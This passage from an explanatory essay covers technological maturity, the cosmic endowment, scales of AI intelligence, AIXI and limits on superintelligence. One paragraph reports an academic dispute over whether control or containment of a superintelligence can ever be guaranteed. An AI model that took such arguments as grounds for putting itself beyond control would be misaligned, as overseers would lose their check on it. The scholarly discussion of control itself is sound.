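The names also differ in how easily anyone could tell that matter had reached its best arrangement. Computation can be measured in bits and operations, so engineers can compare a block of computronium with a physical limit. Pleasure and utility in general have no agreed unit, so nobody knows how to calculate the maximum pleasure per kilogram that "as much as possible" implies.

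## Technological maturity

Technological maturity refers to what a civilization is able to do, whatever it has built so far, while computronium and hedonium refer to matter. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012), Bostrom defines it as having capabilities that afford "a level of economic productivity and control over nature" that comes "close to the maximum that could feasibly be achieved". A fuller version of the definition specifies the maximum given unlimited time and no catastrophe along the way.

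He needed the term to classify existential risks, threats to humanity's entire future. Humanity might die out before it matures, survive without ever maturing, or mature and then squander the result. By "humanity" he means all intelligent life that originates on Earth, including machines. He presumes that a mature civilization could send self-copying probes into space, redesign human biology and build computers that run superintelligent minds.

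### The wording of the definition

Productivity is output per unit of input, but the definition doesn't specify which output. One civilization might excel at making steel and another at making happy minds. A market can compare the two through prices, but an AI that ran everything itself would have no prices to use. Productivity here also has to mean efficiency rather than total output, because, as Bostrom points out, a newly mature civilization will have little more than one planet to work with and will need billions of years to gather even 1 percent of the resources it could eventually obtain.

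"Control over nature" covers abilities that economists would struggle to price, such as moving a planet. The phrase doesn't specify who has that control, which matters if several powers with conflicting aims share a civilization.

Because maturity only requires getting "close to" the limit, a civilization could reach it even if perfection is unattainable. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, for example, never reaches 2 but comes within 1 percent of it after seven terms. Whether a civilization counts as close depends on the scale used to measure its progress. Davidson and colleagues estimate that software and chips could improve by about 19 orders of magnitude. A civilization that had achieved 18 of them would be 95 percent of the way on a logarithmic scale, but its computers would be only a tenth as good as the best possible.

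"Feasibly" is the hardest word to pin down. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) distinguish techniques that are compatible with known physics from those that people could plausibly reach, and admit that the first are much easier to identify. It is also unclear whose efforts count. An intelligent species living in an ocean under thick ice could never light a fire, and so would never learn to smelt metal. That species might be mature without furnaces if "feasibly" refers to what it could do itself. If the word refers to what any civilization could do, the standard is the same for everyone, but some could never meet it.

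### The technological completion conjecture

Bostrom had already proposed the technological completion conjecture in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). It holds that if scientific and technological development does not "effectively cease", humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". A possible technology is one consistent with physical laws and material constraints.

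He never formally defines a basic capability, but he seems to mean what a technology lets people do, not the technology itself. Crossing an ocean by air is a capability, and airplanes and airships are two technologies that provide it. The conjecture predicts that people will gain the capability, but not that they will build airships. The word "important" excludes feats such as carving the complete works of Shakespeare on a cherry stone. The entry on the subject by the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, drops both qualifications. It extends the conjecture to every technological capability that the laws of physics allow, which makes it much easier to refute.

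The argument is that research priorities affect when a capability arrives but not whether it does. Even if nobody pursues a capability, researchers may stumble on an indirect route to it, or general progress in tools and understanding may make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. Reading a person's DNA became much easier through this kind of general progress. The first human genome took an international project 13 years and about $3 billion. A laboratory can now sequence one in a day or so for less than $1,000, so a country that ignored genetics in 1990 can acquire the capability cheaply.

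Bostrom compares research to pouring sand into a box. The box is the space of obtainable capabilities, and he gives it a "large but finite volume". How one pours the sand determines where it piles up first, but enough sand will fill the whole box.

The conjecture applies only if development does not cease, so it could still be true if humanity died out, or a permanent world government banned research, and the capabilities never arrived. Bostrom also allows two kinds of exception. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult for people to develop, however long they tried. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, although research continued in other areas. He accepts that someone might find the general idea plausible without believing that the conjecture is strictly true.

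### Routes that nobody would take

The second kind of exception is more troubling. Suppose a capability depends on physics that only one experiment can reveal, and the best theories of the day imply a real chance that the experiment would destroy everything. The experiment is in fact harmless, but nobody can find that out without running it.

A reader's notes on Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) call cases like this prudential barriers, in which a technology looks too risky to pursue beforehand but people would be glad to have it afterwards. The notes give the example of a new kind of space drive that people might not pursue for fear of vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space that would spread at nearly the speed of light.

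Bostrom's comparison of technological progress to sand filling a box holds only if every part of the box can be reached. Many apparent barriers can be avoided. If an experiment seems too dangerous to try, a better theory might show that it is safe, or nature might have run it already. Physicists used the second argument to defend the Large Hadron Collider, since cosmic rays have been striking the Earth and other bodies at higher energies for billions of years without disaster. Competition also makes dangerous routes more likely to be explored, because it takes only one reckless group to try what everyone else refuses to. A careful AI with no rivals would be the most likely to leave such a route unexplored.

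A barrier that stopped every civilization forever would therefore be unusual, but a single one would make the conjecture false, because the conjecture covers all important capabilities. The concept of maturity could still be used if "feasible" excludes capabilities that no sane civilization would pursue, since a civilization could then be mature without them. But the maximum would then depend on a civilization's temperament. A reckless civilization that ran the experiment and survived would have a higher maximum than a cautious one in the same universe.

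### Plateauing

A mature civilization's progress levels off because almost nothing feasible remains to be developed. Bostrom uses "plateauing" for progress that levels off much sooner, perhaps somewhat above the present level but far below maturity. Progress follows a curve of the same shape in both cases, so a historian living after it levelled off might not know whether the civilization had matured or plateaued.

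In 2009, Bostrom considered three explanations for a permanent technological plateau not far above today's level and found them all weak. Physical law is an unlikely obstacle because it seems to permit far more than people can do now. If the work divides into feasible steps, difficulty only delays progress. Difficulty would stop progress for good only if the next technologies were so complex and so intolerant of error that nobody could build them by trial and error or test their parts separately. The sociologist Charles Perrow has argued that safety mechanisms can make complex systems more dangerous by giving them more ways to fail. Similarly, hiring more guards raises the chance that one is a traitor.

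Bostrom replies that such barriers would have to block biotechnology, nanotechnology, AI and every other route to a radically different condition. This is a good answer to someone who predicts a plateau, but it does less to defend the conjecture, which fails if complexity blocks even one important capability.

His third explanation is that humanity might choose to stop. The choice would have to bind every country and every underground movement for tens of thousands of years. Mind control or total surveillance might enforce it, but could change human life so much that the result would hardly count as a plateau. By 2012 he was treating a stable world regime, kept in power by surveillance and brain-altering drugs, as one way that plateauing could happen.

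He also thinks a plateau is less likely over longer periods. If a civilization has a 1 percent chance of leaving its plateau in any century, it has a 37 percent chance of still being there after 10,000 years and almost none after 100,000. But the argument holds only if the chance of leaving doesn't fall too fast. If it starts at 1 percent and halves every century, the civilization has a 98 percent chance of staying forever. The chance might fall like this under a regime that became steadily better at preserving itself.

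These arguments concern a low plateau, which would leave human life much as it is. They don't rule out a high plateau, where AI far surpasses people but then stalls many orders of magnitude short of what physics allows. A civilization at that level would be very different from ours but not yet technologically mature.

### Having a capability and using it

Bostrom notes in the 2009 paper that obtaining a capability does not imply that anyone will use it. The 2012 definition does not even require a mature civilization to have developed every technology, as long as it could easily and quickly develop and deploy the missing ones if it decided to. A civilization of superintelligent machines that could soon invent the rest would already count as mature.

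Maturity is therefore very close to the law condition of the endpoint stage, except that a mature civilization may have left a few inventions for later. It need not meet the matter condition at all, so an AI that could take Jupiter apart but chooses to leave it intact can still be fully mature.

Bostrom uses the term "unconsummated realization" for a civilization that reaches technological maturity but then does little of value. In his example, machines replace people but have no conscious experience, so the future is rich and capable but nobody enjoys it. Those machines might or might not turn whole galaxies into computronium.

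The two conditions are also far apart in time. A civilization could master technology while it still occupied a single solar system, and then spend billions of years traveling to the matter it knew how to use.

### The cosmic endowment

Writers on the long-term future use "cosmic endowment" for all the matter and energy that a civilization from Earth could eventually obtain. Under standard cosmology, this endowment is finite. The space between groups of galaxies is expanding, and the expansion is speeding up, so light that leaves Earth today will never reach the most distant galaxies. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts the limit at galaxies that are now 16.5 billion light-years away and calls the region within it the affectable universe. This region contains between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars in about 20 billion galaxies, which are less than 5 percent of the galaxies that astronomers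 can in principle observe.

The affectable universe loses about three galaxies a year, or one part in 5 billion, so Ord sees little reason to rush. Waiting a million years would put 0.02 percent of the galaxies out of reach, and the wait would be worth it if it made spacecraft even slightly faster. After about 150 billion years, only the Local Group would be left within reach, the 55 or so galaxies that gravity holds together with the Milky Way.

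How fast a civilization expands matters more than when it starts. A civilization that always travels at a tenth of the speed of light gets a tenth as far as light does in every direction, so it reaches only a thousandth of the volume. A probe that coasts travels less far, because the expansion of space gradually slows it.

Armstrong and Sandberg worked out how a civilization might begin this process. They assume that people will eventually be able to copy anything that happens in nature and automate any task. The project begins with one square kilometer of solar panels on Mercury, which power machines that mine the planet and launch the material into orbit. There the material is made into more solar collectors, which beam energy back for more mining. Each cycle takes five years. Because the power keeps multiplying, the machines would finish taking Mercury apart in about 31 years, removing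 most of its mass in the last four. The collectors would then capture most of the Sun's light.

That energy would power fixed launchers, such as electromagnetic guns, that fire probes directly at every galaxy in range. Each probe carries a rocket for slowing down on arrival and a replicator, a device that can build copies of itself and everything else from local material. The table shows how long the launches would need the collectors' entire output.

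| Launch speed (share of light speed) | Rocket for slowing down | Galaxies in range | Time with 30-gram replicators | Time with 500-ton replicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Fission | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| 80% | Fusion | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| 99% | Antimatter | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

These totals are lower than Ord's partly because Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright galaxies. The six hours in their title depend heavily on the 30-gram replicator, which nobody knows how to build. They defend it by pointing to acorns, which weigh about a gram and grow into large solar-powered structures that make more acorns. The 500-ton replicator comes from a cautious 1980 design. Even that one would need the Sun's output for only a moment by cosmic standards, so the conclusion that there is enough energy holds up well. The obstacle is building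 the replicator, and the completion conjecture is supposed to answer questions such as whether anyone could.

### How much thinking the endowment could support

Bostrom converted the endowment into years of life. If a billion people at a time lived on Earth for another billion years, there would be 10¹⁶ more lives of normal length. Spreading biological humans to other planets would give at least 10³⁴ years of life. If minds ran on computers, the total would be at least 10⁵⁴ years, which he equates with 10⁷¹ operations.

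The last figure is inconsistent with his own assumptions. At his usual 10¹⁷ operations per second for a brain, one year of thinking takes about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so 10⁵⁴ years would take 3 × 10⁷⁸, some 30 million times as many as he states. The figure of 10⁵⁴ years is more plausible. Following Bradbury, he supposes that a star can power 10⁴² operations per second, and he gives the average star a life of 5 billion years. Reaching 10⁵⁴ years would therefore take about 2 × 10¹⁹ stars, and Ord counts between 50 and 5,000 times that many in the affectable universe. Another of Bostrom's estimates, which the EA Forum cites, is about 10⁵⁸ digital minds, a million times the 10⁵² lives of ordinary length that the 2012 paper gives.

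A civilization could perform far more computations by waiting, because the Landauer limit falls with temperature and the universe is still cooling. Bostrom cites a calculation that a civilization could perform up to 10¹²¹ irreversible computations if it saved all its mass and energy until the cooling stopped. Ord warns that no hardware may work at such temperatures. He also notes that Bennett and two colleagues have questioned the advantage of waiting, because today's universe contains plenty of systems that could absorb a computer's entropy for just as little energy. If waiting does increase the total, a mature AI with the goal of maximizing computation might leave its matter idle for hundreds of billions of years, and an observer could mistake it for an AI with no goals.

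Ord also stresses that the affectable universe is only an upper bound. About 98 percent of its matter is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to use, or gas spread so thinly between galaxies that it may not be worth collecting. Starlight is a poor measure of the available energy, because stars turn less than 0.1 percent of their mass into light, while matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7 percent of its mass as energy.

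Ord adds a final level, K4, to the Kardashev scale for a civilization that uses all the starlight in the affectable universe. That is about 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts, or 4.06 on Sagan's formula. Earlier proposals for a Type IV referred to the whole universe, most of which is out of reach.

A K4 civilization could not remain a single mind. Once the expansion of the universe had isolated the groups of galaxies, no signal could pass between them, and each group would have to compute separately. An AI could therefore meet the matter condition across billions of galaxies without ever having one computer that used them all.

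The limit on how much matter a civilization can reach depends on the universe's expansion continuing to accelerate. If dark energy weakened enough, the number of reachable galaxies would be unlimited. Ord suspects that usable resources would still be finite, since most matter may decay before anyone reaches it and other civilizations would claim some of it.

### "Deep Utopia" and the idea of a single maximum

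The most extended recent use of the term is in *Deep Utopia*, which explores what people would do at technological maturity if they had no practical problems left. Bostrom describes a "post-instrumental" condition in which nobody's efforts serve any practical purpose and human nature has become "entirely malleable". *New Book Summary*, a newsletter's digest of the book, mentions his word "autopotency", the power to modify oneself and one's own states of mind. The Independent reported that this future could be years or millennia away.

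A definition that one reader quotes from the book keeps the 2012 definition's control over nature but omits economic productivity. It also refers to what civilization could achieve "in the fullness of time" and drops the word "feasibly". This version avoids the problem of naming an output, and it seems to set one standard for every civilization.

A review in Arena Magazine criticizes Bostrom for never exploring how anything other than humans would fare in such a world, and calls a solved universe ruled by unchanged humans a fantasy. This criticism is about the book's focus on humans, and the definition of technological maturity applies equally to machines.

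In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel points out that even people who could turn a mountain into candy could not all come first in a contest. Bostrom accepts this limit. It bears on the definition of technological maturity because the most control a civilization can have over nature differs from the most that each member can have, since one member's success may be another's failure.

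"The maximum" also assumes that a single maximum exists. Bostrom's box has a finite volume, but that is part of his analogy, and he does not argue for it. If important capabilities were unlimited, as some physicists believe knowledge is, the box would never fill and "close to the maximum" would be meaningless.

A second difficulty is that two societies could end up permanently different because of the order of their inventions, even if both keep up their research. According to the same reader's notes, some technologies make it easier for a society to coordinate and others make it harder. A society that gets the helpful ones first can agree never to build the harmful ones, but a society that starts with the harmful ones may never manage to agree on anything. Counting capabilities by availability helps with the first society, which could still build what it has renounced, but not with the second,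 which either falls short of maturity or has a lower maximum of its own.

The idea of a single maximum is easier to defend when designs only compete for the same materials, as Lloyd's fireball and a cold, slow computer do. A civilization can know how to build both and doesn't have to choose until it starts building. "The maximum" is therefore easier to defend for a mature civilization than for an AI at the endpoint stage, which has already committed all its matter to particular designs.

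## Names for levels of mind and the theoretical maximum of intelligence

A civilization can be technologically mature with any kind of mind. Philosophers, AI researchers and novelists have also ranked minds, usually on scales that start near human level. On most of these scales, the highest level is only the last one the author listed. Universal AI is an exception because its inventors defined it as a maximum.

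### Ladders that start from human ability

In a 2010 paper on the singularity, the philosopher David Chalmers defined three levels of machine intelligence. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Hutter describes AI++ as "incomprehensibly more intelligent than humans". A machine as far beyond AI++ as AI++ is beyond people would still be called AI++. Chalmers allowed for a maximum, listing limits on possible intelligence among the obstacles to an intelligence explosion, but his scale has no level for it.

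Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes three forms of superintelligence rather than successive levels. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. At a million times human speed, it would do a thousand years of thinking in about nine hours. A collective superintelligence is a large group of lesser minds that together far outperform any existing group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human and vastly smarter. Physics limits the speed of a mind and the number of minds, but quality has no unit, so nobody can calculate its maximum. Bostrom thought that any of the three could eventually build the other two, in which case all three could ultimately achieve about the same things.

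A Google DeepMind team led by Meredith Ringel Morris published a ladder with sharper definitions in 2023:

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human |

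"Levels of AGI" rates narrow and general systems separately, so a chess program can be at level 5 for chess alone. Level 5 is the highest because the scale is based on the percentage of people a system outperforms, which can't exceed 100. A machine that barely beats the best person at everything would therefore be at the same level as a planet-sized mind.

Genewein and colleagues use "Competent" as their standard for AGI and set their standard for ASI above level 5 by comparing the machine with large groups of experts. They also considered a stricter test, under which a system is an ASI only if adding a large group of humans to it makes virtually no difference. They rejected it partly because it suggests that people would be obsolete, even though people would still be needed to get results that people find worthwhile. A machine that passed the stricter test could still improve.

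### Powers and archailects

In Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), the laws of nature allow more intelligence the further one travels from the center of the galaxy. Near the center, even human thought is impossible. Earth lies in the Slow Zone, where no machine can be much smarter than a person and nothing can travel faster than light. Godlike minds called Powers live at the outer edge, in the Transcend. Every region except the Transcend limits intelligence, and "Power" covers any mind above the highest of those limits. Powers differ enormously in strength, so the name marks a threshold, as "superintelligence" does.

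Orion's Arm, a science fiction setting that many writers have built together online since 2000, has a more detailed scale. Its singularity levels run from S0, for ordinary humans, to S6, the highest anyone in the setting is known to have reached. Each level is a leap beyond what minds below it can understand. The godlike AIs of the upper levels are called archailects, and their hardware grows with their rank, from moons through planets and stars to networks that span many star systems. Getchell (2005), in *M-Brain, Moon Brain*, describes an archailect that runs on computronium, usually a diamond-like or iron-based material. It has a mass of about 10²¹ kilograms, roughly that of Ceres, the largest object in the asteroid belt. Many in the setting regard this as the bare minimum for a full S3.

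A minimum mass makes sense only for hardware of a given quality. By Lloyd's estimate, one kilogram of solid matter could perform 10⁴⁰ operations per second, equivalent to 10²³ human brains at Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁷ each. If an S3 mind needs the mass of a moon, either its hardware is far from that limit or its thinking takes an enormous amount of computing. The top level, S6, is the highest reached so far in the setting's history rather than a maximum.

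### Intelligence as an average over all tasks

Genewein and colleagues start from the top, with universal AI, and treat AGI and ASI as lower points on the same scale. The scale comes from a 2007 paper by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who are both among the authors of the 2026 report. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) recounts that the pair examined more than 70 earlier definitions before settling on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this phrase into a formula:

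Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

Υ (upsilon) is the score, and π is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action based on everything that has happened so far. μ is an environment, a program that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. The sum covers every environment that a computer could run and whose rewards never total more than 1. *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.

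*K*(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, while one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about 1 in a million. Simple environments therefore count for much more. Legg and Hutter use a programming language in which no complete program is the beginning of another, so the weights add up to at most 1. Any agent's score lies between 0 and 1.

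This ceiling comes from the definition of Υ, not from a discovery about minds. Neither the rewards nor the weights can total more than 1, so no score can exceed 1. With unlimited rewards, the same idea might give a scale with no top. The more substantial result is that a single agent gets the highest score.

### How AIXI gets the highest score

That agent is AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, and uses the weights in the formula as starting probabilities. After each observation it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, so hypotheses that predicted wrongly become less probable. It then picks the action with the highest expected reward over its whole future, averaged over the remaining hypotheses.

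Suppose there were only two environments. Each has two buttons, and the agent gets ten presses. In the first environment, the left button gives a reward of 0.1 each time and the right gives nothing. In the second, the buttons are reversed. If the first has a 1-bit program and the second a 2-bit program, their weights are 1/2 and 1/4. AIXI treats the first as twice as likely, so it presses left. If it is rewarded, it keeps pressing left. If not, it must be in the second environment, so it presses right the remaining nine times. Its score is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 0.9, or 0.725. An agent that tried the right button first would score 0.70.

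An agent that always pressed right would earn 1 in the second environment, where AIXI earns 0.9, but it would earn nothing in the first, so its score would be 0.25. AIXI is optimal in the same sense across all computable environments. No other agent has a higher weighted average reward, although some do better in particular environments. This is because AIXI uses the score's weights as its probabilities, so its expected reward equals its score, and it chooses the actions that maximize expected reward.

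AIXI needs no separate rule for exploration. It runs an experiment only if the expected gain in later rewards outweighs the immediate loss. Its designer must choose how much weight to give distant rewards relative to near ones, because no single weighting is right for tasks that never end.

Some goals have no best agent. For example, if pressing a button after *n* turns is worth 1 − 1/2ⁿ and never pressing it is worth nothing, waiting one more turn before pressing is always better, so no plan is best. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI from rewards to other goals and requires those goals to be continuous. This condition excludes sudden drops, such as the drop from nearly 1 to 0 when the button is never pressed, and ensures that a best agent exists.

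### Why nothing can be AIXI

No computer can run AIXI exactly, because of Alan Turing's halting problem. Suppose a program could always tell whether any other program will eventually stop. Someone could then write a program that applies this test to its own code and does the opposite of what the test predicts. The test would be wrong about that program, so no such test can exist. AIXI would need one to determine which short programs fit its observations, because it would have to identify which of the programs still running will never produce anything.

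A real machine can approach AIXI from below by trying every program up to some length for a limited time, and it does better with more computing power. But brute force remains far from AIXI, because each extra bit of length doubles the number of programs. There are about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰ programs of 400 bits, the length of 50 characters of text. Running each for a single step would take more than the 10¹²⁰ operations that Lloyd estimated for the observable universe since the Big Bang.

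More refined methods exist, and Genewein and colleagues suggest that training a large language model to predict enormous amounts of data roughly approximates the predicting half of AIXI. They admit that the arguments for this are incomplete. They also warn that AIXI is a way of learning, so it should be compared with a finished model only after it has been given the same training data. A specialized model might still do better on a narrow set of tests, but AIXI would eventually outperform it as the set grew broader.

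The score, like the agent, is incomputable, so nobody can measure exactly how far a given system is from the theoretical maximum. Genewein and colleagues say that designing a practical test of general superhuman intelligence remains an unsolved problem.

AIXI also cannot represent itself as part of the world, because it considers only computable environments and is not itself computable. Critics give the example that AIXI could not understand that dropping an anvil on its own hardware would end its thinking. This is a weakness in a model for the final stage, where the AI would be rebuilding the matter it runs on. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) sets out a version of the theory in which agents are part of their environment and can reason about others like themselves.

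Another weakness is that *K*(μ) depends on the reference machine, the idealized computer whose programs supply the lengths. The usual defense is that lengths differ by at most a constant between machines, because any such machine can simulate any other using a fixed interpreter program. But the weights are powers of two, so a 100-bit interpreter can change a weight by a factor of about 10³⁰.

Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 how badly this can turn out. They gave a short program, and therefore a large weight, to a world in which the agent gets no further reward if it departs from a fixed routine. AIXI then sticks to the routine, however foolish, and never learns that the punishment isn't real. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* acknowledges that AIXI may never learn to act optimally, and mentions exploration as a remedy. For example, the agent could pick a hypothesis at random,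 in proportion to its probability, and act on it for a while.

Genewein and colleagues reply that the choice of reference machine is often considered irrelevant in the limit, and that in practice developers can train on plenty of data from the world they care about. That is a good answer for a system that only predicts, because it receives the data regardless of what it believes, and the data eventually outweigh bad initial assumptions. But an agent's actions affect what data it receives, so it can avoid the evidence that would correct it. Each reference machine has its own "most intelligent agent", and some of these agents would seem stupid to anyone.

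### Objections to the scale

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) objects to Legg and Hutter's use of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, as a basis for defining intelligence. Some preference for simplicity is hard to avoid. There are infinitely many environments, so their weights can add up to 1 only if most of the weight goes to a limited number of them. Only a limited number of programs are short, so nearly all environments with long programs must get very little weight. But this argument doesn't require the weight to halve with each additional bit of program length.

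Another fair objection is that the score covers all computable worlds, while people live in only one. Genewein and colleagues reply that the score could count only tasks "of current and future human interest", but would then lose many of the guarantees that make AIXI optimal. They use the score to reason about where ever broader competence leads, not as a test to run. They add that the full set of tasks includes cooperative ones, so in principle a high score does not favor a mind that can only work alone.

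In 2019 the computer scientist Pei Wang gave a rival definition of intelligence as the capacity to adapt "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". AIXI, the supposed maximum of intelligence, has unlimited computing power, so it hardly counts as intelligent by this definition. Wang's definition, which gives no obvious maximum, is closer to what the word usually means, since people admire a clever shortcut more than a search through every possibility.

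### Limits on any superintelligence

An ASI would fall short of universal AI and would also face limits that have nothing to do with the Legg–Hutter score. Genewein and colleagues list six kinds:

| Source of the limit | What an ASI could not do |
|---|---|
| Physics | Send signals faster than light, or store and process unlimited information with finite energy |
| Real time | Rush an experiment that it can't simulate accurately, such as one on a living body or an economy |
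| Handling matter | Build every conceivable arrangement of matter, or build anything instantly |
| Ignorance | Predict or control events perfectly from incomplete and imprecise measurements |
| Complexity | Solve certain problems exactly in any practical amount of time |
| Logic | Settle every mathematical question, or tell which programs will stop |

Meeting the law condition would not remove any of these. Genewein and colleagues also admit that the list helps little with concrete predictions, such as whether an ASI could cure aging or simulate a whole brain.

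The firmest limits come from logic. Kurt Gödel proved that for any consistent set of axioms that a program can list and that is strong enough for arithmetic, there are statements about whole numbers that the axioms can neither prove nor disprove. An AI could add axioms to settle those statements, but others would remain undecided.

New physics probably would not remove the limits on what a machine can compute. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that no machine, however intelligent, can break the laws of physics or compute something that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, cannot. He links the two limits by arguing that everything in nature seems to obey quantum mechanics, that a quantum computer can simulate any quantum system, and that an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer if it has enough time. An AI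 that mastered physics could therefore do some calculations far faster, as quantum computers do when they factor large numbers, but it could not compute anything that an ordinary computer cannot. This conclusion, the physical Church–Turing thesis, is well supported but is not a theorem. The physicist Roger Penrose has proposed that consciousness may involve physics that no computer can reproduce.

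Fox also warns against applying limits from logic too broadly. In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued that nobody could guarantee control of an arbitrary superintelligence, because a way to do that would also solve the halting problem. Fox finds that the theorem behind such arguments does not apply to every trait of a machine, so it may be possible to prove that some machines are intelligent or contained.

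Limits from complexity theory are less settled. The central question is whether P equals NP, which roughly asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. If the two differ, as most experts believe, some of these problems will be impractical for any computer once they are large enough. A stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, sets a minimum rate at which the time to solve one standard logic puzzle must grow with its size. *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* (Moon, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models produced a proof in October 2026 that this hypothesis is false, which rules it out as a limit on superintelligence.

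A month later, AI systems at Anthropic and OpenAI proved a limit that does hold. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the arithmetic needed to compute the permanent, a quantity calculated from an *n*-by-*n* grid of numbers, grows faster than any fixed power of *n*. The determinant, which differs from the permanent only in some minus signs, is easy to compute. Aaronson, a computer scientist, had lowered his confidence that P and NP differ from 97 to 95 percent after the October result, and he raised it to 96 after this one.

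Even a proven limit may matter little in practice, because most such limits apply to exact solutions in the worst case. Genewein and colleagues give the example of chess, where perfect play would take an enormous search, yet programs far short of perfection beat every human. To matter in practice, a limit would have to cover approximate solutions too, and theorists know much less about those. It may be impossible to work out how good an approximation can get without finding the approximation and running it.

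### Why more speed or more minds may not be more intelligence

In a 2012 paper, Hutter considers what exactly would explode in an intelligence explosion. He imagines a virtual world inhabited by software minds and run on computers that keep getting faster. If the minds and their surroundings speed up together, the only change the inhabitants notice is that the outside world appears to slow down. People outside see the minds accelerate until nobody can follow them. Eventually the activity might look like noise, because perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from random data.

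Speeding up only the minds gives them longer to think about each event. Their decisions should improve, but there may be a limit to what anyone can conclude from the same few facts. Vinge made a similar point in 1993, when he asked whether a dog's mind running very fast for a thousand years would ever arrive at a human insight. Speeding up only the surroundings brings more information for each decision and leaves less time to consider it.

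Extra computing power could instead be used to run more minds. Each mind would have no more computing power than before, so its intelligence would stay bounded even if its software improved. The society as a whole might become more intelligent, as an ant colony seems cleverer than an ant. Hutter doubted that this could continue without limit, and saw no clear link between the number of people involved in a decision and how intelligent the decision is. But the 2026 report, which he co-wrote, suggests that millions of human-level AIs might form a superintelligent organization, and raises the question of which tasks this would work for. Testing a million drug candidates is easy to divide among many AIs, but seeing a connection between two distant fields may need one mind that understands both.

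Hutter also distinguishes two directions of growth that match the two conditions for the endpoint stage. In an inward explosion, a fixed amount of matter becomes an ever better computer until it is computronium. In an outward explosion, computers of fixed quality spread until all the matter within reach is in use.

Intelligence has an upper limit on the Legg–Hutter scale, and Hutter concedes that at face value this would make an intelligence explosion impossible. Restating a score *I* as 1/(1 − *I*) would remove the limit and restore the explosion, but Hutter finds this unconvincing. A chess program whose score rises steadily from 0 to 1 is only slightly better at each moment than it was just before, and changing the formula does not improve its play.

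He takes more seriously the reply that tiny differences near the top might be decisive, as a hundredth of a second can be in a race. In a society of near-perfect minds, the one with a very slightly higher score might end up with all the resources.

If intelligence is measured on a bounded scale, the room for an explosion depends on where humans are on that scale. If they are near the bottom, the rise to the top could look like an explosion to them, even though it must end. If they are already near the top, machines with vast computing power would be somewhat smarter than people but not incomprehensibly so. Hutter doubts that humans are close to the maximum but says he cannot rule it out. Measurement cannot settle the question because nobody can compute the score.

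### Solved games

The maximum level of performance is easier to identify for single tasks. In tic-tac-toe, a player who makes no mistakes never loses, and the strategy is easy to learn. Hutter writes that in a world consisting only of tic-tac-toe, computers could become infinitely fast without anyone playing better.

The ceiling is on the result a player can guarantee, so perfect players can still differ in how often they beat careless ones. In tic-tac-toe, seven of the eight replies to a corner opening lose against good play, compared with four of the eight replies to a center opening. The corner is therefore the better choice against a careless player, although both openings lead to a draw against a perfect one.

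Larger games also have a limit in perfect play, but it is harder to reach. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved in 2007 that checkers, with about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, is a draw. Chess has roughly 5 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions. Genewein and colleagues conclude that an ASI could not play provably perfect chess, but this seems too strong for an AI at the endpoint stage. Recording whether each position is a win, a loss or a draw takes at most two bits per position, or about 10⁴⁵ bits in all. At Sandberg's density for molecular storage, that would fit into some 7 × 10²⁰ kilograms of diamond, less than the mass of one of Getchell's moon brains. Hutter also suspected that perfect chess was possible, but thought that the universe probably has too little matter for perfect Go. Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ positions, far more than the 10¹²⁰ bits in Lloyd's most generous estimate for the observable universe,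 so perfect play would require some undiscovered shortcut.

### The matrix multiplication exponent

Matrix multiplication, the main operation in today's neural networks, combines two *n* by *n* grids of numbers into a third. Each of the *n*² entries in the answer is a sum of *n* products, so the school method takes *n*³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two grids with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method repeatedly to blocks of larger grids reduces the total to about *n* to the power of 2.81. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power that methods can get arbitrarily close to.

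By 2024, decades of work had lowered the best known exponent for matrix multiplication to 2.371339. No method can go below 2, because it has to write down the *n*² entries of the result. No one had ruled out an exponent of exactly 2, and Alman and Li (2026) noted that many mathematicians expected it to be the true value.

In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof that 9/4 is achievable, using a link with the multiplication of polynomials. The proof did not construct the faster method, but *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) soon did. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) showed that the ingredients of this approach could not give anything below 9/4, though a cleverer approach might still have done better.

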